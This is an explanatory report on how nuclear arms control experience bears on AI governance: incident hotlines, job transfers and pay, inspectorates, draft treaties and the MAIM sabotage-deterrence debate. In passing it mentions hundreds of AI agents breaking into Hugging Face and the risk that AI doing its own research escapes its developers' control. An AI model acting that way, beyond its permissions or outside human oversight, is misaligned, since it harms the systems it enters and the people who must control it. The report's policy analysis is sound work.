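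### Did arms control specialists bring this about?

Brookings and Tsinghua University have held unofficial talks on AI and national security since 2019. Such talks let experts try out ideas that officials can't yet discuss, and according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, this dialogue helps inform official discussions.

Two participants, Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, published proposals shortly before the September summit. Sisson proposed that only humans be allowed to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposed a military hotline for AI incidents, which a government could use to say that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. He also wanted to ban AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons, and to agree on a definition of "meaningful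 human control" so that the two countries couldn't use the term for different levels of autonomy.

The governments then agreed on an incident channel, and two months later on human involvement in military decisions. This sequence suggests that the proposals had influence, but the details match them less well. Jiang asked for a military line, while the public descriptions of the channel don't place it with the armed forces, and the officials who presented the idea were in charge of finance and trade. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals, and the leaders announced neither red lines around nuclear command nor a definition of human control.

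The 2024 statement is also weak evidence of the dialogue's influence. The talks had been running for five years by then and may well have helped, but the timing doesn't establish that they did. Influence in the other direction is better documented, since Jiang's proposal built on what Biden and Xi had already said.

Nuclear specialists are also trying to use AI diplomacy to reduce nuclear risks. Perry World House has started a project to find AI agreements that would do this, because it doubts that Cold War arms control can be rebuilt for three nuclear powers. It argues that critics overstate the problem of AI's speed, since armed forces take years to absorb new technology. That argument is plausible for nuclear command systems but less so for an incident channel, which has to deal with whatever agents companies are testing at the time.

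#### Is this the skill that transferred best?

Confidence-building has arguably gone further between governments than any other arms control method. The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel, but have no agreement to count each other's chips or inspect each other's data centres. Confidence-building was the easiest method to adopt because it needs no inspectors or new hardware, and neither side has to give anything up.

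But an idea can spread without the people who know how to use it. Hotlines are well known, and a Treasury official could suggest one without a former arms negotiator's help. The NNSA's work with Anthropic is better evidence that a skill transferred, because nuclear weapons experts wrote the indicators and checked a filter that then ran on real conversations. Comparable work on the incident channel would include writing the message format, setting the threshold and training the duty officers. People who have run a risk reduction centre know how to do much of this, but neither government has said who will do it.

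## Retraining, jobs and pay

Most arms control specialists who take up AI know how to check a claim from someone they don't trust, but they have to learn the technology behind the claim. For example, a duty officer from a risk reduction centre could write the message format for an AI incident channel, but might not be able to tell from a server log what an AI agent had done.

| Profession | Usable skill | Missing skill | Closest current work |
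|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector | Comparing records with what is on site, sampling, writing careful reports | Chip hardware, data-centre operations | AI verification research, or enforcement at an AI company |
| Weapons-laboratory physicist | Knowing which details matter to a weapon, handling measurement error and secrets | Machine learning, programming, evaluation statistics | Testing models for weapons risks |
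| Negotiator | Drafting, finding terms that rivals can accept | How companies build, test and release models | Government or UN work on AI, or policy at a company |
| Export-control analyst | Tracing buyers, owners and end uses | Chip hardware, how cloud companies rent out computing | Chip export policy and enforcement |

Only the physicist's route has a clear job market. AI companies advertise for people who can test models for weapons risks, but publicly advertised jobs in AI verification research seem to be very rare.

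### Jobs at AI companies

The closest match for a weapons physicist is Anthropic's *Research Engineer/Scientist, CBRN (Rad/Nuke)* job, advertised at $315,000 to $340,000 a year. The person hired would measure how much a model helps with nuclear work, build classifiers, and contribute to risk assessments that inform decisions on releasing models. Anthropic wants deep knowledge of nuclear physics, engineering or security, and familiarity with the NNSA's programmes. It also wants machine learning skills and the ability to write production-quality Python code.

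Few people have all of this. Anthropic calls it "a rare combination" and encourages nuclear experts who lack some of the qualifications to apply anyway. Shaw and colleagues also describe the pool of qualified people as "shallow" and say there is a lot of competition for them.

Evaluation statistics is probably the easiest of the missing skills for a physicist to learn, because physicists already work with measurement error. Suppose an old model gets 52 of 100 nuclear questions right and a new one gets 60. The standard error of the difference is about 7 points, so two equally good models would differ by 8 points or more about a quarter of the time. The evidence is weaker if the 100 questions are 20 topics with five variations each, because a model that gets one variation right will often get the other four right too. Models can also answer the same question differently each time, so testers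 have to ask each question several times.

Another post, Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Radiological & Nuclear Harms* (2026), involves reading real conversations and deciding whether a user is doing harmless research or trying to cause harm. Applicants must have worked in content moderation or a similar job enforcing a platform's rules. Familiarity with IAEA safeguards is only preferred, so a content moderator with a physics degree could meet the minimum requirements when a career inspector does not.

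Anthropic asks for much more weapons experience from the person who helps set the rules. Its *Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High Yield Explosives* (2026) describes a job shaping how AI systems handle sensitive information on these subjects. Another Anthropic listing, *Policy Manager*, requires a PhD in chemistry or a related field and at least five to eight years in chemical weapons or explosives defence. In August 2026 the company also advertised for someone to work on non-CBRN weapons (*Policy Design Manager, Conventional Weapons*, 2026).

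Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) counted 32 openings at Anthropic for preventing dangerous uses of its models and concluded that talent was "flocking to the private sector instead of government". The openings show demand, but they don't show how many people have moved or where they came from. Anthropic was also hiring analysts to work on financial scams and cybercrime, so the number of weapons jobs may be well below 32.

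### Inspectors, negotiators and export-control analysts

An inspector's daily work has close parallels in a data centre. IAEA inspectors audit accounts and check that a plant's construction matches its declared design, according to IAEA's *Nuclear Safeguards Inspector (P3)* (2025). OPCW inspectors who specialise in chemical production do mass balance calculations, according to OPCW's *Inspector (P-3)*. Inspectors verifying a chip register would need to do all of these checks and also recognise a fake server or a tampered chip.

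The IAEA requires new inspectors to have knowledge or experience of the nuclear fuel cycle, treats experience of verification as desirable but not essential, and gives them six months of training. An AI inspectorate might do the same, hiring engineers who already understand data centres and teaching them to inspect. It would still need former inspectors to run the course, plan visits and decide what to do when a host refuses access, but it might not need many.

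Some negotiators already handle AI for their ministries. For those who want to join a company, the best fit among the job notices is Anthropic's *National Security Policy Lead* (2026), which pays $295,000 to $345,000 for work on national security challenges involving AI. A negotiator would understand what governments can accept, but would have to learn how a company decides that a model is ready for release.

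Calvin Duff is one diplomat who has moved into AI policy. According to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *2026 AI Policy Fellows*, he spent ten years in the British Foreign Office, with postings in Hong Kong and Zimbabwe. Before that he built neural networks for brain-computer interfaces at NASA, so he already had the technical skill that most diplomats lack. His published biography describes political reporting rather than arms control.

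Export-control analysts may need the least retraining, since governments already control chip exports and need people to check the buyers. They would need to learn which chips can work together in a large training run, and how a buyer could rent computing power abroad instead of importing chips. Most of this work is probably in existing government offices, which may be why it is hard to find in listings for new AI jobs.

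### Two training programmes

The Carnegie-funded accelerator at the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) is for people with about 7 to 10 or more years' experience in nuclear policy or a related field. *IST Launches the Andrew Carnegie AI–Nuclear Policy Accelerator* (2026) describes a five-day course in the San Francisco Bay Area, monthly online seminars, and small groups that produce policy tools, all between March and December 2026. The $400,000 grant comes to about $15,000 for each of the 26 members.

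Over 100 people applied. Institute for Security and Technology's *Meet the Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator Inaugural Cohort* (2026) lists where the members work:

| Employer | Members |
|---|---|
| US armed forces and Defense Department | 8 |
| US civilian agencies | 6 |
| US nuclear weapons laboratories and plants | 4 |
| Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre for the US government | 2 |
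| NATO and the UN | 2 |
| Nonprofits, a university and a funder | 4 |

None of the accelerator's members works for an AI company. They keep their jobs during the programme, and the institute chose them partly for how close they are to decisions. The accelerator is therefore meant to add AI knowledge to nuclear careers, not to move people out of them. This could be useful for AI governance. One member comes from the State Department's risk reduction centre, and the institute describes another group that develops verification technology at the NNSA. But five days in California is too short to teach anyone to build or evaluate a model, so the members will mostly learn which questions to ask.

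The AIxNuclear Research Fellowship pairs an AI specialist with a nuclear specialist for ten months of part-time research, which ends in a report they write together. The Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and the Council on Strategic Risks, a Washington think tank, offer it only to US citizens at an early or middle stage of their careers. Fellows get mentors, training in policy writing, and help moving into public service.

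The pairing is a sensible response to the shortage of people who know both fields, because neither fellow has to master the other's subject. It also tests whether they can work together on a real problem, which a seminar doesn't. But it is hard to scale, since each pair needs mentors and most of a year to produce one report. The accelerator is the better model for a government that wants many officials to understand AI a little better. The fellowship seems more likely to produce people who could design a verification method.

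The council's Converging Risks Lab (CRL) and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) offer a third option, a course of about seven months for mid-career people in national security and technology, according to their *AI & National Security Convergence Fellowship*.

Full-time AI policy programmes give people a stronger push to change careers. IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* offers three months of full-time work, with a stipend of $24,000 for senior fellows and $18,000 for others. The senior stipend is equivalent to $96,000 a year, but a mid-career official might have to give up a secure job to take the fellowship, with no guarantee of another afterwards.

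#### What the change is like

Dominic Brennan had a technical background and needed to learn policy. He designed algorithms and simulated reactor fuel for his doctorate in nuclear engineering, and became interested in how far people can trust algorithms to make decisions. He said in an interview that he was "starting from scratch" and didn't know which authors to read (Brennan 2025, *IGCC Postdoc Dominic Brennan Talks Nuclear Reactors, Algorithms, and Emissions*).

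He found a boot camp on nuclear policy through LinkedIn and attended it in 2024. His employer gave him time off, and the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC), which ran the camp, paid for his trip from England. There he could ask what he called "really dumb questions" of the people whose work was on the reading list. In September 2025 he began a fellowship with IGCC in Washington, studying where algorithms could raise or lower nuclear risk.

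Brennan's account suggests that contacts and time off mattered at least as much as the course material. But he is one person, speaking to the institute that trained him, and his new subject is still partly nuclear. He also moved early in his career, when he had less salary and seniority to lose than a veteran inspector.

There is very little outcome data to compare with his story. The accelerator's first cohort does not finish until December 2026, and neither the accelerator nor the Berkeley fellowship appears to have published figures on what participants did next. A useful record would show how many participants still worked on AI two years later, compared with applicants who narrowly missed a place. Without that comparison, evaluators could credit a programme with career changes that would have happened anyway.

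### The pay gap

Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior machine learning engineers at the frontier may earn $500,000 to $3 million. They give no source for either range, but readers can check the inspector range against official pay scales.

UN professional staff receive a net base salary plus a cost-of-living adjustment. An ordinary inspector is usually at grade P-3, where the base is $71,335 to $92,127, according to the International Civil Service Commission's *Salary scale for the Professional and higher categories*. *Post adjustment classification memo for January 2026* (Pagan, 2026) lists an adjustment of 53.1 percent for Austria, where the IAEA has its headquarters. The base and adjustment together come to about $109,000 to $141,000.

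Job notices give similar figures. The IAEA's *Safeguards Inspector (Radioanalyst)(P3)* listed starting pay of about $107,000, and its *Senior Inspector(P5)* listed $157,000. The OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, listed pay of $10,501 a month for a P-4 post in 2025. Outside the UN, *Nuclear Specialist* (2026) advertised a two-year post on nuclear energy at NRDC, an American environmental group.

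| Post | Pay per year | Tax |
|---|---|---|
| OPCW inspector (P-3) | $105,000 | After tax |
| IAEA inspector (P-3) | From $107,000 | After tax |
| OPCW inspectorate post (P-4) | $126,000 | After tax |
| IAEA senior inspector (P-5) | From $157,000 | After tax |
| NRDC nuclear specialist | $115,000–130,000 | Before tax |
| Anthropic nuclear enforcement analyst | $245,000–285,000 | Before tax |
| Anthropic nuclear research engineer | $315,000–340,000 | Before tax |
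| OpenAI biological and chemical risk researcher | $295,000–445,000 | Before tax |

The Uppsala estimate is therefore somewhat low for inspectors, especially senior ones. It also leaves out benefits such as rent subsidies, education grants and six weeks' leave. The pay gap is much smaller for weapons specialists than for senior engineers, but it is still large. A nuclear inspector who became an enforcement analyst at Anthropic could roughly double their salary before tax, and company shares might add more.

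Andersson Sundén and colleagues say arms control has recruited from fields where people had few private-sector alternatives. The companies' notices suggest that this is changing for some weapons specialists, so existing inspectorates may face more competition for staff even if no AI treaty is signed.

#### Paying an AI inspectorate

In an AI inspectorate, technicians could count chips and check seals while a smaller group judged whether training records were plausible, so not every visit would need a senior machine learning engineer. If the inspectorate had 100 inspectors, about as many as the OPCW, paying them $125,000 each would cost $12.5 million a year. Paying 20 of them $500,000 instead would add $7.5 million, a small amount for a group of governments.

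The UN pay scale would be the harder problem. An under-secretary-general, at the top of the scale, would take home about $265,000 in Vienna on the same formula. Member states might refuse to pay an engineer nearly twice as much as the head of the organisation, even allowing for tax. They could create a separate scale, borrow engineers from national testing institutes, or hire people who would accept less because they believed in the work. Borrowed staff would cost the inspectorate less, but other governments might doubt their independence.

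### The seven-year limit

The OPCW also normally limits professional staff to seven years of service, because member states want it to be a "non-career organisation". The turnover also opens posts to people from more countries. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that the limit "already drives brain drain", but they don't say how many people have left because of it.

Member states have tried to soften the rule. In *Report by the Co-Facilitators on the Tenure Policy*, Gordon and Ward Neiman (2023) found wide support for modest changes but no consensus on rehiring former staff, which some delegations feared would disadvantage under-represented regions. The compromise allowed one-year extensions in exceptional circumstances, up to three years past the limit (OPCW, 2023). These extensions could cover up to ten people (OPCW, 2025). The 2025 decision also opened up to 20 posts at a time to former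 staff, normally after a three-year break, and let those rehired serve another seven years. Member states will review the change in 2027.

The OPCW has a separate scheme for rehiring former inspectors, with a three-year maximum, but it doesn't help much if few of them are still qualified or want to return. In 2026 the OPCW had to advertise one such post a second time (*Inspector (Advanced Health and Safety Specialist) (P-3) Rehire (Re-advertised)*). The pool was tiny because candidates had to be former inspectors with current paramedic registration and recent clinical experience.

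With a seven-year limit on service, an inspectorate of 100 would have to replace at least 14 people a year. If each new recruit needed six months of training, as at the IAEA, about seven of the 100 would be in training at any time. Resignations for better-paid jobs would raise both numbers.

A short term might suit engineers, though. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, so an engineer who left industry seven years ago could be badly out of date. Knowledge of how hosts hide things or delay visits stays useful for much longer. An AI inspectorate could therefore give engineers terms of two or three years and let experienced inspectors stay for a full career.

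Frequent departures would create a security problem, because an engineer who had inspected one company's data centre could be very valuable to its competitors. The inspectorate could bar former staff from joining an AI company for a year or two. This would reassure the companies it inspected but make the job harder to fill at UN pay.

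## Did nuclear-trained experts steer AI governance toward treaties between states?

The evidence mostly suggests that nuclear experts are not the reason people want to govern AI with treaties, inspectorates and hotlines, the familiar tools of nuclear diplomacy. AI companies and AI researchers made most of the well-known treaty proposals, and several nuclear specialists advised against them. Few arms control specialists have retrained for AI, although a small group can still have a large effect if others adopt its ideas.

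### What would count as steering

To show that people trained in arms control or nonproliferation led others to prefer treaties between states to other ways of governing AI, one would need evidence that these specialists proposed treaties early and that people with power took the idea from them. One would also need evidence that without the specialists, AI governance would have relied more on something else, such as company policies or domestic law. This last point can't be tested directly, so the best substitute is to ask whether people with no nuclear training reached the same idea on their own.

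Treaties are also only one kind of state-centric model, in which governments make, keep and enforce the rules. The EU's AI Act is another, but it regulates companies and doesn't bind a rival power such as China. A nuclear expert who wants a national licensing agency for AI is therefore not steering governance toward treaties by asking for one.

### Who proposed what

Scholars were comparing AI with nuclear weapons before chatbots made the subject popular. In 2021 the historian Waqar Zaidi and the political scientist Allan Dafoe looked for lessons in the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal, rejected by the Soviet Union, to put atomic energy under an international authority. That year a legal scholar also sketched an International Artificial Intelligence Agency modelled on the IAEA.

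The idea reached a much larger audience in spring 2023. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called in TIME magazine for an international moratorium on frontier AI development. As MIRI's *Refining MAIM* recounts, he wrote that the signatories should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. In May Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the US Senate that the IAEA was a precedent for regulating technology, according to Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence?*

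OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, which followed on 22 May 2023, proposed "something like an IAEA" for AI projects above a certain level of capability or compute. The agency would inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and limit how widely they could release a model. Altman wrote it with fellow OpenAI founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. The six people they thank include AI policy researchers but apparently no career arms control specialist. CyberScoop's *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?* reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon backed the idea.

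Later proposals were more detailed. Haydn Belfield, an AI policy researcher at Cambridge, wrote *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* in September 2024. He proposes national rules for AI companies and an international agency to check that each country enforces its own rules. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", only countries that passed the agency's checks could import the most advanced chips. The United States and its allies would train frontier models in a joint project.

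Belfield says he borrowed ideas from the nuclear field because governments might find it easier to control the supply of chips than the supply of nuclear equipment. Each dual-use item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) drew on a different nuclear idea, deterrence, and proposed that rivals restrain each other by threatening sabotage. MIRI's draft treaty against superintelligence came out eight months later.

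| Date | Proposal | Authors' background |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Lessons for AI from the Baruch Plan (Zaidi and Dafoe) | History and political science |
| March 2023 | Moratorium, with airstrikes if necessary (Yudkowsky) | AI safety research |
| May 2023 | IAEA-like agency (OpenAI) | AI company founders |
| September 2024 | Four institutions, including an IAEA and an NPT for AI (Belfield) | AI policy |
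| March 2025 | Deterrence by threat of sabotage (Hendrycks and colleagues) | AI research and technology companies |
| November 2025 | Treaty led by the US and China (Scher and colleagues) | AI safety research |
| 2026 | New international AI inspectorate (Uppsala event) | Arms control |

Only one proposal in the table, the Uppsala one, came from arms control specialists, and it appeared about three years after OpenAI's. This order doesn't fit the idea that nuclear experts taught people in AI to want treaties. However, the table leaves out many less famous proposals, and a thorough search might find an earlier one by a former inspector.

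Autonomous weapons are an exception, because there the claim is fairly accurate. Governments gave the subject to disarmament diplomats, who already worked within a weapons convention, so a new protocol was the obvious thing to negotiate. But campaigners and the Red Cross pushed for binding rules at least as hard as the diplomats did.

### The nuclear specialists who objected

Less than three weeks after OpenAI's post, Ian Stewart of the James Martin Center argued against it. He accepted that IAEA safeguards give real confidence about nuclear material. But as Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, pointed out, nobody had established a credible path by which AI would destroy the world. He took from nuclear history the lesson that states act together only once they agree that a threat is real and what it consists of. He also pointed to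 the dominance of private companies and the difficulty of safeguarding something intangible, according to Digital Watch's *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?*

Afina and Lewis (2023) rejected the nuclear model more bluntly in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*. Patricia Lewis is a nuclear physicist who used to direct UNIDIR, where Yasmin Afina is a researcher. They argued that nuclear safeguards work because nobody can build a bomb without special materials, and inspectors can detect tiny traces of them. AI is mostly software, and developers give some of it away. They preferred a regulator that would let companies release products in stages, like the US Food and Drug Administration, and an international panel to collect evidence, like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. They also suggested the International Telecommunication Union, whose members regularly revise the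 world's radio rules.

Three years later, Stewart's point about consensus has held up best, since the United States and China have agreed to report incidents to each other but have not agreed to any limits. Afina and Lewis were too quick to say that IAEA-style checks couldn't work at all, because training a frontier model does need a scarce physical input. They also wrote that there was no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI. There is still no proof that AI could cause human extinction, but loss of control is no longer purely hypothetical after hundreds of AI agents broke into Hugging Face.

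His lesson has the uncomfortable implication that governments may act only after a disaster. Helen Toner, an AI policy expert then on OpenAI's board, told CyberScoop that people who want controls now are asking, "Can we not skip that step?"

A 2023 essay from the think tank CIRSD described the same division. It placed Altman and the AI critics Gary Marcus and Rumman Chowdhury among the supporters of an IAEA for AI, and "experts in the nuclear field", including Stewart, among the opponents. That label fits Matt Korda, who tracks nuclear arsenals at the Federation of American Scientists, better than it fits Bill Drexel and Michael Depp, who were technology researchers at CNAS.

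Other specialists had more practical doubts. Carl Robichaud, the nuclear grantmaker at Longview, told CyberScoop that most states join the IAEA for its help with radiotherapy and power plants. He liked the idea of an agency that spread AI's benefits, but he thought the market might spread them by itself. In that case, an AI agency would have much less to offer countries in return for accepting inspections. Robert Trager, a political scientist, knew of no case in which major powers had limited a technology they considered very important to their security and had no military substitute for.

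By 2026 some nuclear specialists had moved further from treaties. Shaw and colleagues, who started the Asilomar process, write that states have become less dominant in governing dual-use technologies and that this is unlikely to change. They want AI companies to help make the rules, which is close to the opposite of steering governance toward treaties between states.

### Making a treaty look possible

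Specialists could also have steered the debate less directly, by making an AI treaty look like something governments know how to do, and so harder to dismiss as science fiction. There is some evidence for this. Robichaud told CyberScoop that the systems for controlling nuclear weapons "started off really weak and have gotten better over time", which is encouraging for anyone designing an AI inspectorate. Baker built much of his case for AI verification on the same history, and Scher and colleagues link their draft treaty to existing agreements.

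But a researcher at MIRI can read the INF Treaty without meeting the people who negotiated it. Borrowing from the treaty shows that past arms control still has influence, but it is weaker evidence that the specialists now working on AI have steered its governance.

Those specialists seem to have joined this part of the debate rather late. In September 2025 RAND published *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). The contributors included Vaynman and Volpe, who developed the "dead zone" theory, and James Fearon, who studies why states go to war. Miles Brundage, whom OpenAI had thanked more than two years earlier for his help with its IAEA proposal, also contributed.

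Nuclear experience can also lead to proposals other than treaties. In *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, McNamara (2024) suggests graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, a Cold War idea in which one power takes a small voluntary step, keeps to it, and tries to persuade the others to respond in kind. McNamara thinks the EU might go first, because it is behind in AI and cares less about military advantage. But restraint by a power that is already behind may give the leaders little reason to slow down.

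Nuclear-trained experts probably had a clearer effect on which dangers people discuss than on treaties. They helped companies and governments test models for weapons risks, which turned a vague fear of catastrophe into specific questions. Biosecurity experts and AI safety researchers, who were worried about the same weapons, share the credit for this.

### The draft treaty against superintelligence

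The draft by Scher and colleagues shows what a full treaty might contain. Its purpose is to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers can build it safely. They think this could take decades. Besides the chip register and the training limits, the main provisions are these:

- The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that could change the rules. Other powerful states might join later, but the council would stay small so that it could act quickly.
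- A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and checks, while American and Chinese intelligence agencies would also do their own checking.
- Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. Later, tamper-resistant features in the chips could show whether they were training a new model or running an existing one, so fewer visits would be necessary.
- Members would put pressure on countries that refused to join, using sanctions and visa bans. If necessary, they would disrupt dangerous projects.

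Scher and colleagues want global membership because one country halting alone would gain little time. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if only the United States stopped, and that the next country would probably need a couple of years if China stopped too.

Their case for accepting the drawbacks of a treaty compares risks. Many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10 percent, whereas the nuclear industry guards strictly against dangers hundreds of times less likely. But the 10 percent figure summarizes expert opinions, which vary widely. In a 2023 survey that these treaty advocates cite, 38 percent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI outperformed humans at every task, while most gave a lower figure.

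Even a 1 percent chance of extinction would justify large sacrifices, but a halt might not reduce the risk enough, because a treaty might push development into secret projects run by the least cautious governments. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would also mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, exposing some secrets, and creating openings for authoritarian abuse. They say the political will for it doesn't exist yet, and they include a staged version that starts with smaller steps.

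The motive for the draft came from AI research. MIRI wants a halt mainly because it thinks nobody knows how to make a superintelligent system follow human intentions, a problem with no counterpart in a missile treaty. Yudkowsky had called for a similar halt in 2023 without prompting from nuclear experts. If arms control specialists had ignored AI completely, MIRI would very likely still want a treaty, although perhaps a less detailed one.

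### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Deterrence also concerns relations between states, but it can begin without an agreement. In nuclear strategy, mutual assured destruction (MAD) means that neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed an AI version, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the AI data company Scale AI.

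Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, set out the reasoning roughly as follows:

1. A state that had superintelligence to itself could develop new weapons so quickly that it might overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents.
2. The rivals couldn't trust a promise not to do this, so they would see the project as a threat to their survival.
3. The likeliest way to get so far ahead is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people. This could also make the developer lose control of its AI, which would alarm even its allies.
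4. Rivals can interfere. Frontier data centres are huge, hot and hard to bury, most AI companies have weak security, and chips come through a fragile supply chain.
5. Rivals would therefore threaten sabotage, starting with covert action and cyberattacks and ending, if necessary, with physical attacks on data centres.
6. A state that expected this would avoid an open bid for dominance. Over time, the rivals could add agreed verification to their spying, with the threat of sabotage still behind it.

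#### Would the threat deter anyone?

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, all security scholars at RAND, doubted that the threat of sabotage would persuade a state to give up its AI project. They argued that the state would lose the project either way, so it might as well try.

Suppose a state gains *G* if it races and succeeds, but loses *L* if rivals stop it, which happens with probability *p*. Racing has no expected net gain if *p × L* is at least *(1 − p) × G*, which means that *p* must be at least *G / (G + L)*.

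| What happens to a state that rivals stop | *G* | *L* | Minimum *p* to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| It loses only what it spent on the project | 100 | 10 | 91 percent |
| It also suffers heavy sanctions or attacks | 100 | 100 | 50 percent |
| It suffers nuclear retaliation | 100 | 1,000 | 9 percent |

Nuclear deterrence can work even when retaliation is uncertain, because the loss would be so terrible. Sabotage imposes a much smaller loss, so it would have to succeed almost every time to deter.

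Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined state. The state would have to spend heavily to protect its project, which would slow it down. It would also reveal its intentions by ignoring earlier warnings, and the threat of harsher responses might steer it away from the riskiest methods. This is a reasonable defence of a ladder of responses, but these benefits are more modest than mutual deterrence.

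*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and sabotage, rivals would have only missiles left to threaten them with. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that states should avoid protecting their projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation. But any company with a valuable model has good reasons to protect it from both ordinary thieves and foreign governments.

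#### Seeing the danger in time

MAIM would require rivals to know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that observing progress reliably is harder than MAIM's proponents admit. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes a race to superintelligence dangerous with or without MAIM. That is true, but MAIM relies on visibility more than most plans do, because a state that misjudges a rival's progress may attack too early or too late.

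David Abecassis, who also worked on MIRI's draft treaty, objected that an intelligence recursion might last only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put its length at months to years. Nobody has observed one from start to finish, so both sides are relying on forecasts.

Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that deterrence needs a precise red line. American generals have hinted at nuclear retaliation for a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and nobody has tested where the limit is. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a blackout is obvious to everyone, whereas a company could hand over more of its research to AI each week without outsiders noticing when human researchers stopped mattering to the work.

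Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubted that retaliation would be as reliable as in the nuclear case, or that a victim could always tell who had attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja responded that MAIM relies on stopping a project before it succeeds, so it needs neither retaliation nor a known attacker. They compared it with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Their response answers the objection, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to fire back, whereas an attack on a Chinese or American data centre would be an attack on a nuclear power.

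#### Who defended it and who didn't

Scholars of deterrence were mostly sceptical. Rehman and his co-authors called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja replied that it was self-defence against a bid for total power. Lonergan's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025) used MAIM as an example of the hype about military AI among people in the industry. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposed mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

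AI policy researchers also made some of the criticisms, so professional training doesn't fully explain the disagreement. But an AI researcher and two technology executives brought this idea from nuclear strategy into the debate, and people who study nuclear strategy explained why it might fail.

### Is counting and capping a category error?

A more basic criticism is that AI is unsuited to arms control. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, say it is a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that states can count and cap. In one day, the same model can help a lawyer with a brief, a criminal with phishing emails and a biologist with a protein, without any change that an inspector could count.

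(The section containing this argument was largely written by Claude, as the two authors disclose. The ideas came out of a conversation between one of them and the model. This doesn't make the argument wrong, but it complicates any attempt to trace it to a human author's training.)

Dodge and Hochberg also distrust China. Dodge works on national security at the National Institute for Public Policy in Virginia, and Hochberg is a physicist who founded chip companies. They expect China to sign a treaty, break it, and gain an advantage while the United States complies. They cite German violations of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet violations of later agreements as precedents. They would rather the United States deny China chips, chipmaking tools, software and cloud access, and develop AI as fast as possible.

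They are right about rules that depend on what a model is for, but their argument about limits on compute is weaker. Their own plan also depends on tracking chips, because they want controls on chips "already in the wild", and nobody could enforce those controls without finding out where the chips are.

Their evidence of poor enforcement is useful, though. A Reuters review of more than 50 Chinese tender documents found at least 11 organisations seeking restricted American chips through cloud services, and Singapore has charged three men over servers with a disguised destination. This is a problem for export controls, and also for a chip register. They are more selective about history, leaving out the INF Treaty's first three years, when the Soviet Union destroyed more than 1,800 missiles while American inspectors watched.

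*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) makes a calmer version of the case in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits. It points out that nuclear nonproliferation works as an export cartel, so it needs to control something that outsiders can't get elsewhere. One company in Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips and depends on one Dutch supplier for its machines, but competitors could catch up. The value of AI also rises gradually, whereas even one old nuclear bomb changes how other states treat its owner.

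Belfield found the same concentrated supply chain encouraging. The two views differ partly because he assumes that the best models will keep needing far more compute, and he accepts that his plan would be much less attractive if algorithms improved enough to change that. The disagreement also depends on which models are dangerous. Controlling the largest clusters of chips could help a great deal if only the most advanced models are dangerous, but if a slightly older, freely available model is good enough for most military and criminal uses, a cartel controlling those clusters would do little to prevent them.

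### Companies, poorer states and everyday harms

In 2023 companies built 51 notable machine learning models and governments built two, according to *AI and the A-bomb*, a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article by Klyman and Piliero (2024). Governments have no monopoly on the chips, talent or knowledge needed to build such models. Klyman and Piliero add that users can cheaply remove a model's safeguards by training it further on dangerous data. A treaty between governments would reach companies and users only through domestic law.

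AI companies may have their own reasons to like the nuclear comparison. When OpenAI proposed an international agency, it also argued that models below a significant capability threshold should be exempt from licences and audits, and it described the risks of existing systems as similar to those of other internet technologies. The agency didn't exist yet, so it put no burden on the company, whereas stricter rules for current products would have. We have no proof that this was OpenAI's motive, and the proposal did give the agency real powers. Still, it helps explain why an AI company might be keener on an IAEA for AI than some nuclear experts were.

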